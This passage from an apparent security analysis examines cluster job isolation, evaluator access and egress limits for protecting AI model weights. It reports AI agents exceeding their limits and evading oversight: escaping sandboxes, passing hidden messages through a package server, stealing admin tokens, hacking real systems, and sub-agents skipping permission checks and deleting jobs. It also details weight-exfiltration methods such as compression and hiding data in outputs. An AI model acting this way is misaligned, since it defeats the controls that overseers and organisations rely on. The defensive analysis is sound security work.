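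The developer could instead send the activations to a separate job on the cluster, where the evaluator's code analyses them and exports only a small set of results. The code never runs beside the weights, and the developer can tightly limit outbound data. This depends on isolation, because the evaluator's job must be able to access the activations but not anything else.

### The evaluator as a cloud customer

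Evidence from cloud computing is much more relevant to an external evaluator than to a developer's own teams. Like a cloud customer, an evaluator has no reason to open the training team's folders, so strictly isolating its job would interrupt very little legitimate work.

Cloud companies also plan for worse behaviour than a developer would expect from an evaluator. They rent whole machines to strangers, give them administrator rights, and have to assume that some will attack other customers. A boundary that holds against those attacks should also hold if an intruder compromises the evaluator's software or a model under test takes over the evaluator's machine.

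Oracle has described how it separates such customers on InfiniBand in its clusters of NVIDIA GB200 machines. This was difficult because InfiniBand's designers had planned for many users but not for hostile ones. The subnet manager, which controls the fabric, also has to communicate with the customers' machines over that same fabric. Oracle's method has six main steps:

1. During manufacturing, staff record the hardware identifier of every network adapter and switch. Oracle uses these records to map which device belongs at each end of every link.
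2. When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control software gives it a new partition key. As each machine joins, the software registers the machine's adapters under that key, and the subnet manager loads the key into the adapters and the switches they connect to.
3. The adapter checks each packet's partition key, and the switch checks it again, dropping any packet with the wrong one. Customers can't replace the adapter's built-in software with their own, because the adapter accepts only signed versions.
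4. All machines also belong to a default partition, which they need for contact with the subnet manager. Oracle gives them limited membership, so they can't use this partition to reach one another.
5. A customer with administrator rights can change an adapter's identifier to imitate someone else's machine. The subnet manager compares each identifier with the map and shuts down the link where the wrong one appears, leaving the genuine machine connected.
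6. To stop a customer from impersonating the subnet manager, Oracle gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily. The adapters also block customers' machines from sending the packets that reconfigure the fabric.

When a customer gives up a machine, Oracle removes the machine's adapters from the partition. Oracle also regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's settings to catch differences.

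NVIDIA now offers similar protections as ready-made profiles. The General profile is for a cluster with a single tenant, and the Bare Metal Cloud profile separates tenants with partition keys. The Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile separates them more strictly by adding keys for all the main kinds of management traffic, a list of permitted hardware identifiers, and limits on how many management requests each machine can send. A related tool checks the configuration and suggests repairs.

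A developer that uses its cluster alone would probably choose the General profile, so it would need to change the settings before admitting an evaluator. The secured profile looks like the sensible minimum. Oracle found that a tenant with elevated privileges can change the identifier that determines which partition an adapter joins, although NVIDIA presents partition keys as protection that even such a tenant can't bypass. The list of permitted identifiers may therefore matter a good deal.

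These are the vendors' own accounts of products they sell, and neither includes results from an independent attempt to break the isolation. Oracle's measures cover only the network that carries RDMA traffic between machines. Storage and NVLink are on separate networks, so a developer would still have to restrict the evaluator's storage permissions and keep the evaluator's machines out of any NVLink partition that holds the weights.

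Unlike a cloud customer, an evaluator also needs access to another party's job, the one running the model. The developer has to leave open a path to that job, and a hostile evaluator would attack through it. Oracle's design could close off the rest of the cluster, but it can't make that path safe.

### A test environment with internet access

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six were hacking exercises that used an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Fortune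 (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The boundary between the test environment and the internet failed. Anthropic said that the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents are weak evidence that this separation would have held under attack, since the models were looking for targets elsewhere. But blocking the test environment's outbound traffic would have prevented the break-ins, and stricter isolation between Anthropic's own jobs would not have.

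In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions the company set for resuming outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after pausing them. By default, an evaluator must run these tests in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's interface. The keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox, so a model that takes over the sandbox can't steal them. Evaluators should check the configuration before each evaluation and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should also monitor the tests as they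 run and stop any that go out of bounds.

Anthropic can ask partners to follow these outbound rules, but it doesn't control their machines. Running the test environment on its own hardware would let Anthropic enforce the rules, but would also bring a model with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack closer to the weights. A developer can get that control without most of the risk by hosting such tests on dedicated machines with no connection to the research cluster.

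### The contractors' key

Another incident at Anthropic shows how an outsider can misuse a model without accessing its weights. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff rate and produce training examples, exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's model interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

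The contractors had this access for several weeks, and for about two of them they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and did not reach customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that a group including an Anthropic contractor had gained access to Mythos Preview after guessing where to find it. Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. This may have been the same episode, but the two accounts don't establish that.

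The interface kept the contractors away from the weights, but the developer failed to control who could use which model. Isolation between jobs wouldn't have helped, because the inference job can't distinguish a request made with a stolen key from any other. The developer could have limited the damage by giving each partner a key that works for only one model, only from the partner's own network, and only until the partner's work ends. Full job isolation puts the same kinds of restrictions on a job's identity.

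### Hiding the test from the developer

Like developers, evaluators have secrets to protect, including the content of their tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the content of a test could train its model to hide an ability, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Test material can also get into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

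Isolating jobs from each other does little to protect the evaluator from the developer, who administers the machines and can read what runs on them. Even with a contract or a promise not to keep logs, the evaluator still has to trust the developer. Confidential computing, which prevents even a machine's operator from reading a job's memory, could protect both sides. The evaluator's prompts would be run on the developer's weights inside a protected environment, often called an enclave, and only the agreed results would be released.

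OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for such work, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving data and computing took just over one minute, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this pilot used only public material, so it didn't show two organisations protecting real secrets.

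In a 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts in a secure enclave. One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed record of the software it is running. Each side uploads its material and code, and nothing runs until both approve. Either side may black out secret parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out. After the test, the enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down.

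This procedure can put an evaluator's code beside the weights. The protection comes from approving that code and limiting what leaves the enclave, so the procedure covers a case in which ordinary job isolation fails.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the technical report. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or have the tool check it, because rewriting Gemini's software with only open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. Since Google owned the model and ran the cloud, the evaluators had to trust the company more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

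The pilot also ran on a single H100, while the example checkpoint would need at least 25. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next milestone. The 2024 team warned that on a larger cluster, the timing of messages between accelerators could reveal details of the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

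### What the EU code requires

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows exceptions if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators must get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

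Charnock and colleagues think that queries with minimal information meet the code's "best practice" standard, and that full inspection of internals falls under its more innovative methods. If they are right, developers can often comply without letting any outside code onto the cluster. The code's provisions on evaluators and unreleased weights require developers to add security measures when they grant deeper access, and to harden the interfaces to unreleased weights, for example by limiting how fast data comes out. These provisions do not call for fabric isolation between jobs. Evaluators must have suitable security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

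The code also calls for background checks on contractors who might reasonably obtain access to read or change unreleased weights. This requirement wouldn't necessarily cover contractors like those with the stolen key, who could use a model but not read its weights.

Under one rule, the developer may not store or analyse a test's inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This keeps the questions secret, but it also removes records that could reveal a theft or a misused key. The developer can still measure how much data an evaluator receives without reading it. If the evaluator normally gets a few megabytes of text a day, someone removing a 2-terabyte checkpoint would stand out. If the evaluator is exporting activations, its normal traffic could be large enough to hide the theft.

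## Can an attacker with cluster credentials go round the isolation?

An attacker with the right credentials can go round fabric isolation by copying a checkpoint from storage. Full job isolation is harder to go round because it limits which credentials give access to the weights and which machines those credentials work from. It still fails if the attacker has the credentials of an administrator who can change its rules.

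### The case that isolation is wasted effort

The objection has four premises:

1. Some people and programs must be able to read the weights, or to start jobs that can.
2. A serious attacker can steal the credentials of one of them.
3. The scheduler and the storage service treat the thief exactly like the real holder, so the thief never meets the boundary between jobs.
4. The effort that goes into that boundary would do more good elsewhere.

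If all four are true, a developer should stop building boundaries between jobs. Some people and programs clearly need the weights, but it is less clear that attackers can get the right credentials, or that those credentials let them avoid every boundary.

Several works support parts of this argument without reaching its conclusion. RAND estimated that, at a weakly protected company, leading state-backed groups have a better than 80% chance of success with exposed credentials and crime syndicates a 60 to 80% chance. The Kubernetes documentation warns that an attacker who takes over one machine may find permissions there that give access to others. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests of rented AI clusters for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found one cluster where a single key gave access to every machine, but they recommend adding layers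 of isolation.

### The odds of stealing the right credential

Many thieves take whatever credentials they find. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, collected keys from infected machines regardless of what each one opened. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 credentials in use on a cluster open the checkpoint folder. A thief who steals one at random has a 30% chance of getting the weights. If full job isolation leaves only 50 credentials that open the folder, the chance falls to 2.5%.

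These numbers are invented, but they show that isolation helps less as the attacker steals more credentials. With ten random credentials, the chance that at least one gives access to the weights is 97% without isolation and 22% with it. With 50, it is 72% even with isolation. A state-backed group would find out who works on the training run and target those people instead of choosing at random.

So the objection's assumption about theft is reasonable for a patient, well-funded attacker but much weaker for an opportunist. It also leaves out that attackers usually start with a minor credential and use it to get a better one, which full job isolation can make harder.

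### What six kinds of credential open

The table covers six credentials on the example cluster, one at a time. In each case, we assume that the attacker starts with only that credential, and that different people administer the scheduler, the storage, the fabric and the outbound rules.

| Credential | What it gives the attacker | What fabric isolation still denies | What full job isolation still denies |
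|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's token | Every file and job the researcher may use | The memory of other jobs' machines | The checkpoint, unless the researcher's current work needs it |
| Control of one machine | Everything stored or running on it | Other machines' memory, if switches or a locked-down DPU enforce the rules | The checkpoint, if no key on the machine opens it or controls the scheduler |
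| Scheduler administrator | Any job, on any machine, under any identity the scheduler can assign | Very little, since a job with the right identity can read the checkpoint | A way to send the weights out |
| Storage administrator | Every file | Nothing that matters | A way to send the weights out, and readable weights if another team holds the encryption keys |
| Fabric manager | Control over which machines can exchange traffic | Nothing | The checkpoint in storage |
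| Owner of the cloud account | Machines, storage, networks and permissions | Nothing | Nothing in that account |

Under full job isolation, how useful a researcher's token is to a thief depends on the researcher's current work. If the researcher is fine-tuning the best model, the thief can ask the scheduler for another fine-tuning job and read the weights from inside it. Most other researchers' tokens, such as those of people only running small experiments, don't open the checkpoint.

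An attacker with a scheduler administrator's credentials can start a job under the training run's identity, so the storage service has no basis for refusing it the checkpoint. The attacker still has to get the copy out of the cluster, which is harder if those credentials can't also be used to change the outbound network rules.

The fabric manager's credential lets an attacker cancel fabric isolation for the whole cluster, but it doesn't give access to any files. To read the training run's memory, the attacker would also need a machine on the fabric and a key to the memory that the training program has registered for remote access. An attacker who can steal a storage credential instead would have little reason to do this.

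Anyone with owner access to a cloud account can turn off the isolation between its jobs, because that isolation is only a group of settings within the account. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights in a second account with different owners. An attacker who took over the research account would then get the experiments, but could not reach the weights unless the research account had permissions in the second one.

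### One key for the whole scheduler

The job scheduler Slurm shows how an attacker can get from a minor credential to a major one. When a request to start a job arrives from another machine, Slurm has to identify the account that sent it. Many installations use a small service called MUNGE for this. On the sender's machine, MUNGE creates a short-lived encrypted message identifying the account. On the scheduler's server, MUNGE decrypts the message and reports the account. Every machine in the cluster uses the same secret key. Slurm's newer built-in method also relies on a shared key.

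Anyone who can read that key can produce a valid message in any user's name, including an administrator's. An ordinary job can't read it, because only the service and the machine's administrator have permission. But an intruder who escapes from a container and takes over the machine becomes its administrator, and so can read the key. Taking over even the least important machine can therefore give an intruder control of the scheduler.

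Giving each experiment its own machine and an identity with few permissions doesn't solve this problem, because every machine needs the scheduler's key. The developer can instead run two schedulers with different keys, one for untrusted experiments and one for the machines that hold the weights. Idle machines then can't move automatically between the two groups. Kubernetes avoids part of the problem by giving each machine its own certificate. An administrator can also restrict each machine to the secrets its jobs need.

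Shared keys also weaken isolation outside the scheduler. Nanos and colleagues tested a cluster where the provider's own key gave administrator access to every machine without a password. In another case, a monitoring dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own data, but the key behind it gave access to every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. Only the display enforced the separation, so anyone who used the key directly could bypass it.

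### How agents climbed at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-ins of summer 2026 are good evidence for the objection, because OpenAI's agents got far by using shared services and stolen credentials. According to a timeline by Nanos and colleagues, on 8 May an agent trying to get internet access attacked Artifactory, a server that supplies outside software packages to OpenAI's sandboxes. The agent discovered that it could leave files there, then ran out of budget. Four days later another agent found a file the first had left, and soon many agents were using the server to leave each other messages.

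On 26 May the agents used the server to reach the internet. A new model that began training in June found the messages already there. By 26 June it had found a way to run its own code on the server, and other agents used this to take administrator tokens. OpenAI discovered the activity on 4 July, after the agents had overloaded the server. It fixed the flaws and cleared the messages, but the agents had set up a new message board by 8 July.

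Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems faster. From 9 July, they exploited a program that processes datasets to get the credentials it held, then ran their own code on the company's machines. About 13 hours later they had administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face hasn't explained exactly how they spread. It had no policy on the affected cluster to reject containers configured to control the machine they run on.

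The agents in this timeline passed messages through a package server. No job read another's memory over the fabric, so partition keys would not have stopped them. But the server was dangerous because every sandbox could write to it, which full job isolation is supposed to prevent. If each group of sandboxes had used a separate, read-only copy, the second agent would never have found the first one's file.

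The Hugging Face case weakens the assumption that an intruder who starts with a minor credential will be limited to minor access. The intruder there gained greater access in less than a day. A developer that gives every job a narrow identity but leaves a few powerful tokens on a shared server may gain very little protection.

### Rules enforced outside the machine

An attacker who controls a machine doesn't necessarily control the rules about what that machine can reach. If switches or a DPU enforce those rules, the attacker also needs credentials for those devices.

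A DPU has to be set up correctly, though. Nanos and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the server's administrator by default. In that mode, someone with full control of the server can reach the card's processor through a private link, and may be able to change the firewall that is supposed to contain them. NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode that closes the link. After checking only a handful of providers, the testers had found at least one server with the link open.

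Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't change the card's software, so an attacker's changes to that software can also persist from one job to the next. A developer that wants to reuse a machine after an untrusted experiment needs to reinstall the card's software as well.

Switch rules can be wrong too. On one InfiniBand cluster, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers could see 532 names and endpoints on the fabric, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, the testers' four machines belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 machines on the fabric but couldn't send a test message between their own. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it finished setting it up.

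The testers stopped once they could see the other machines, so they did not show that they could have read anyone's memory. But in both cases the fabric had partition keys and was still not isolated. A developer can catch this kind of mistake with little effort by checking which machines are visible from inside an ordinary job.

Getting control of a machine in the first place was sometimes easy. The flaw in NVIDIA's container software that Wiz disclosed in July 2025 still worked at several providers during the tests, from April to July 2026. The testers escaped from the container into a virtual machine, which they didn't try to break out of. At the worst provider, customers shared Kubernetes control services running software more than two years old. The testers built an attack there in an afternoon that ran code in another customer's environment, which they had set up as the target.

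The tests covered 32 clusters at 25 providers, but Nanos and colleagues describe individual failures and don't give a failure rate. They tested separation between customers, which is only a rough guide to separation between one developer's jobs. Frontier developers tend to rent whole machines without the provider's software on them, and usually give the provider only read access. That protects them from some of the provider's mistakes, but their own engineers then have to configure the boundaries and can just as easily leave a default partition active.

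### Separate administrators

A scheduler administrator's credential shouldn't also give an attacker control of the fabric. If separate teams run the scheduler and the fabric, an attacker needs credentials from both teams to start a job and connect it to the training machines.

This separation disappears if the scheduler can adjust the fabric's boundaries automatically, as Slurm can with NVIDIA's control software.

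A compromise is to let the scheduler rearrange the boundaries among research machines while a different team controls the boundary around the machines with the weights. That boundary rarely needs to change, since a training run lasts for weeks or months. The same team should also control which jobs can start on those machines. Otherwise the attacker could use the scheduler to start a job there.

Separation of duties also has to cover the machines that administrators use. If the scheduler team and the fabric team log in through the same server, an attacker who controls that server can wait for both teams to log in and gain the access of each.

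### Anthropic's ten controls

In February 2026, Anthropic published a list of ten notable security controls for its model weights. Anthropic explicitly assumes stolen credentials in only two of them, but several others would also hinder an attacker who has stolen credentials.

| Control | Does Anthropic's description assume a stolen credential? | What it does against a thief who has one |
|---|---|---|
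| Limits on outbound bandwidth | No | Slows the removal of the weights |
| A second employee approves access | No, though it assumes that one point may fail | Forces the thief to deceive or recruit someone else |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | No, it helps prevent the theft | Little |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | No, it helps prevent the theft | Little, if the thief already has a working session |
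| Only approved devices can log in to systems with weights | No | Blocks a login from the thief's own computer |
| Weights can't go to storage outside the company's perimeter | No | Blocks a copy to the thief's own cloud storage |
| Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour | Yes | Makes a stolen session expire |
| Separation between more and less sensitive networks | No, it assumes a compromised system | Limits where the thief can go next |
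| Central monitoring for unusual activity | No | May reveal the thief |
| Privileged requests must come from approved networks | Yes | Makes the credential useless from outside |

The hourly login helps against someone who finds an old token in a forgotten file, but it does little against someone with a live session on the cluster. At full speed, that person could copy the example checkpoint 90 times in an hour, and once they have a copy in another folder, they no longer need the original session.

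The rule about approved networks does much more to answer the objection, because a request must come from an approved network as well as carry the right credential. How much this achieves depends on how large the approved network is. If it includes the whole cluster, an attacker who has hijacked an experiment can use a stolen storage credential from there. If it includes only the machines that run jobs with the weights, the attacker has to get code onto one of those machines first.

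This rule depends on the boundary between jobs, because a developer can only configure the storage service to refuse requests from experiments if the experiments have their own machines and network addresses. Full job isolation can therefore make a stolen credential useless almost anywhere an attacker might try it, so the objection is wrong to treat credentials and isolation as alternatives, at least in that case. An attacker who can make the scheduler start a job on an approved machine still gets past the rule, which is another reason to give those machines their own scheduler.

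Outsiders can't easily judge how well Anthropic's controls work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 report lists the same ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them. Anthropic doesn't reveal which six. Those details would help an attacker, so the redaction is understandable, but because of it, readers can't tell whether the network rule covers a whole cluster or a few machines. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3" and is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

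### Whether anyone notices

Isolation can also make theft easier to detect by making the attacker take more steps. Without it, a thief with a researcher's credential only has to open a file that the researcher opens every week. Isolation may force the thief to escape from a container, take over the scheduler, start a job on an unfamiliar machine and find a way out. If each step has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on, the chance of catching the thief rises from 20% for one step to about 59% for all four.

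Real alarms aren't independent, and a skilled attacker will avoid the ones they know about. The 2026 intrusions also went unnoticed for days or weeks. OpenAI's agents used the package server for eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, and it noticed because they overloaded the server. The agents returned on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't detect that they had gained wider control until 19 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems in about four days, which is fairly quick, but in four days a thief could copy out the example checkpoint at only 6 megabytes per second.

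An accident at Anthropic also went unnoticed until it caused damage. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' actions.

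No one stole a credential in this incident. The agent's own permissions were enough to delete jobs that apparently weren't its own, so a thief with the same permissions could have deleted them too. Full job isolation would have limited the agent to its own jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

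More steps therefore give a developer more chances to notice an intruder, but only if the developer records activity at each boundary and someone responds. A refused connection from an experiment to the checkpoint storage is a particularly good sign of an intruder, because legitimate experiments don't need that access. On a cluster without that boundary, the connection succeeds and looks like ordinary work.

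### How the developers stand against states

The objection is most persuasive when the attacker is a state, and the leading developers are not well protected against states. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

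Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Even a company that fully meets SL3 isn't expected to stop leading state-backed groups.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about the precise rating, since outside reviewers could easily miss a control that the company has not disclosed, but they could just as easily miss a forgotten checkpoint or a shared key.

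But Anthropic's own account suggests much the same level. In February it excluded sophisticated insiders, which already left it short of SL3. It also excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. In its August report, it wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws.

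According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than its defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers.

The ratings cover whole companies, including their buildings and staff, so they don't show whether boundaries between jobs are a weak point. But they make it unwise to assume that a state would fail to get an administrator's credential. A developer should expect full job isolation to delay such an attacker and give some chances to detect them, but shouldn't rely much on fabric isolation. Criminals and opportunists are less likely to get that credential, so narrow identities can still be enough to stop them from stealing the weights.

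Rosen's remedies fall between the two sides of the argument. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that she wants the companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can reach. A developer that applies the network and employee restrictions to each job separately is already building most of full job isolation. Rosen also warned that the measures could slow the development of new models, which may be why neither company has gone further.

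## Would the same effort protect the weights better elsewhere?

A developer would usually protect its weights better by spending on storage permissions and egress limits than on fabric isolation. The case against full job isolation is much weaker than the case against fabric isolation, because the measures critics prefer all need some boundary around the jobs that hold the weights. The number and placement of these boundaries depend partly on their cost.

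### What isolation costs

No frontier developer appears to have published a figure for the cost of isolating its jobs. The best evidence is from August 2026, when OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but had to check each workload individually. By mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its Astra models were waiting to move to the new environments.

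Isolation caused only part of this delay. OpenAI was also extending its monitoring and gathering evidence that its models behaved as intended. Fortune reported that OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development if a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and the company treated Astra as such a model. OpenAI was also changing a working cluster in a hurry, which probably takes more effort than building the boundaries in from the start. The announcement estimates the extra computing for monitoring, not for isolation, at about 20% of the inference that OpenAI monitors.

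Fabric rules probably slow jobs very little, because switches and adapters check partition keys in hardware as they forward traffic. Virtual machines and encryption add more work, and the slowdown depends heavily on the job.

Idle machines may well cost more. As an invented example, suppose two research groups share 100 machines, and each group independently needs 70 machines on half of all days and 30 on the rest. Together they use 90 machines on average. If the developer instead reserves 50 machines for each group, they use only 80 on average, because neither group can use the other's idle machines. The loss shrinks when many jobs share each pool, so a developer loses much less by splitting a cluster into two or three large pools than by reserving machines for every small job.

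Isolation also takes skilled staff. RAND (2024) expected a company at SL3 to have at least two dozen security staff or 5% of its workforce, whichever is greater, and a company at SL4 to have about 100. Those teams would do far more than isolate jobs, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

Researchers also lose time. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, read the weights directly and would break its SL3 rules. But any serious attempt to restrict access to the weights would slow researchers in this way, whether or not the developer also separated its other jobs.

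### Egress limits

An egress limit slows a theft even if the thief controls everything inside the network. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that model weights might be much easier to secure than most sensitive files because they are so large.

The example checkpoint would take 23 days to leave at one megabyte per second, but only about 2.3 days if the thief first compressed it tenfold. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful. RAND advised assuming that this copy is at least ten times smaller than the weights in memory. It pointed out that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits. Many models also use only some of their weights for each word, so the theft of even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

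The table shows how long the example checkpoint would take to leave under several limits, if the thief used all of the permitted traffic.

| Limit on outbound data | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte per day | 2 days | About 5 hours |
| 100 gigabytes per day | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month, RAND's ceiling for an isolated network at SL5 | 40 months | 4 months |
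| 5% of the weights per year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |

For a model of this size, RAND's SL5 ceiling is looser than its SL4 example. SL5 includes the SL4 controls and also requires several people to review every transfer, so the ceiling isn't the only barrier. But a fixed number of gigabytes can easily be wrong for a particular model, and RAND acknowledged that the right threshold needs more research.

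The main difficulty is that a developer can't set the limit below what it has to send its customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimated that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text per day. With a single limit of that size, an attacker could send out the compressed checkpoint in about five hours. A developer can divide the traffic among many sites and give each a lower limit, but an attacker who controlled several sites could take a different part of the weights from each. The researchers propose compressing the text before it leaves, which would let the developer set a lower limit without sending customers less text.

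Outbound data is easier to limit on a research cluster because the cluster doesn't serve the public. Most experiments only need to send out a few measurements and charts, though some produce much larger activations or datasets. The developer still has to protect the copies of the weights that serve customers, since a thief can try to steal those instead.

An egress limit only slows a theft, so it also does little good unless someone notices the theft before it finishes. OpenAI took eight weeks to notice its agents using the package server, and a thief would need less than half that time to remove the full checkpoint at one megabyte per second.

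The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

The tenfold figure matters a great deal, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic it is in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They pointed out that a thief can accept compression that badly damages the model, because repairing it with further training costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer couldn't accept that damage because it needs the compressed model to run well immediately.

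The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, further training restores some of what the model lost in compression. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The compression column is relative to original weights of 16 bits each.

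| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% | 70.5% |

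The smaller model survived fourteenfold compression almost intact, while the larger one lost much of its ability at elevenfold. The difference may be due to the repairs, which used about 1 billion tokens of text for the smaller model but only 50 million for the larger one. A thief with a frontier model would have good reason to use more. The researchers also suggest that compression of more than 100 times may be possible, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights of another model, Llama-3-70B, matched the originals, and they didn't test whether that model still worked.

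Tenfold compression is therefore a sensible assumption for planning, but hundredfold compression is still speculative. Both models in the table are tiny by current standards. If a developer already stores its weights in eight bits, a thief would also achieve only half the compression, because the original file is smaller.

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft in which an intruder on an inference server hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers. The number of days it takes is

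T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

One estimate assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights and 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text per day, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image per day, the compressed theft takes less than four days.

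These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the daily chance of detection is 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft succeeds only about 15% of the time. The results also assume that using more accounts doesn't make the thief easier to detect, which seems unlikely with 200,000 of them. Still, they show why a developer that offers images or video needs a separate output limit for the servers that hold the language model, since those servers mainly need to send text.

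The researchers tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress:** Extra training raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.
- **Changing the weights repeatedly:** The server regularly rearranges its weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
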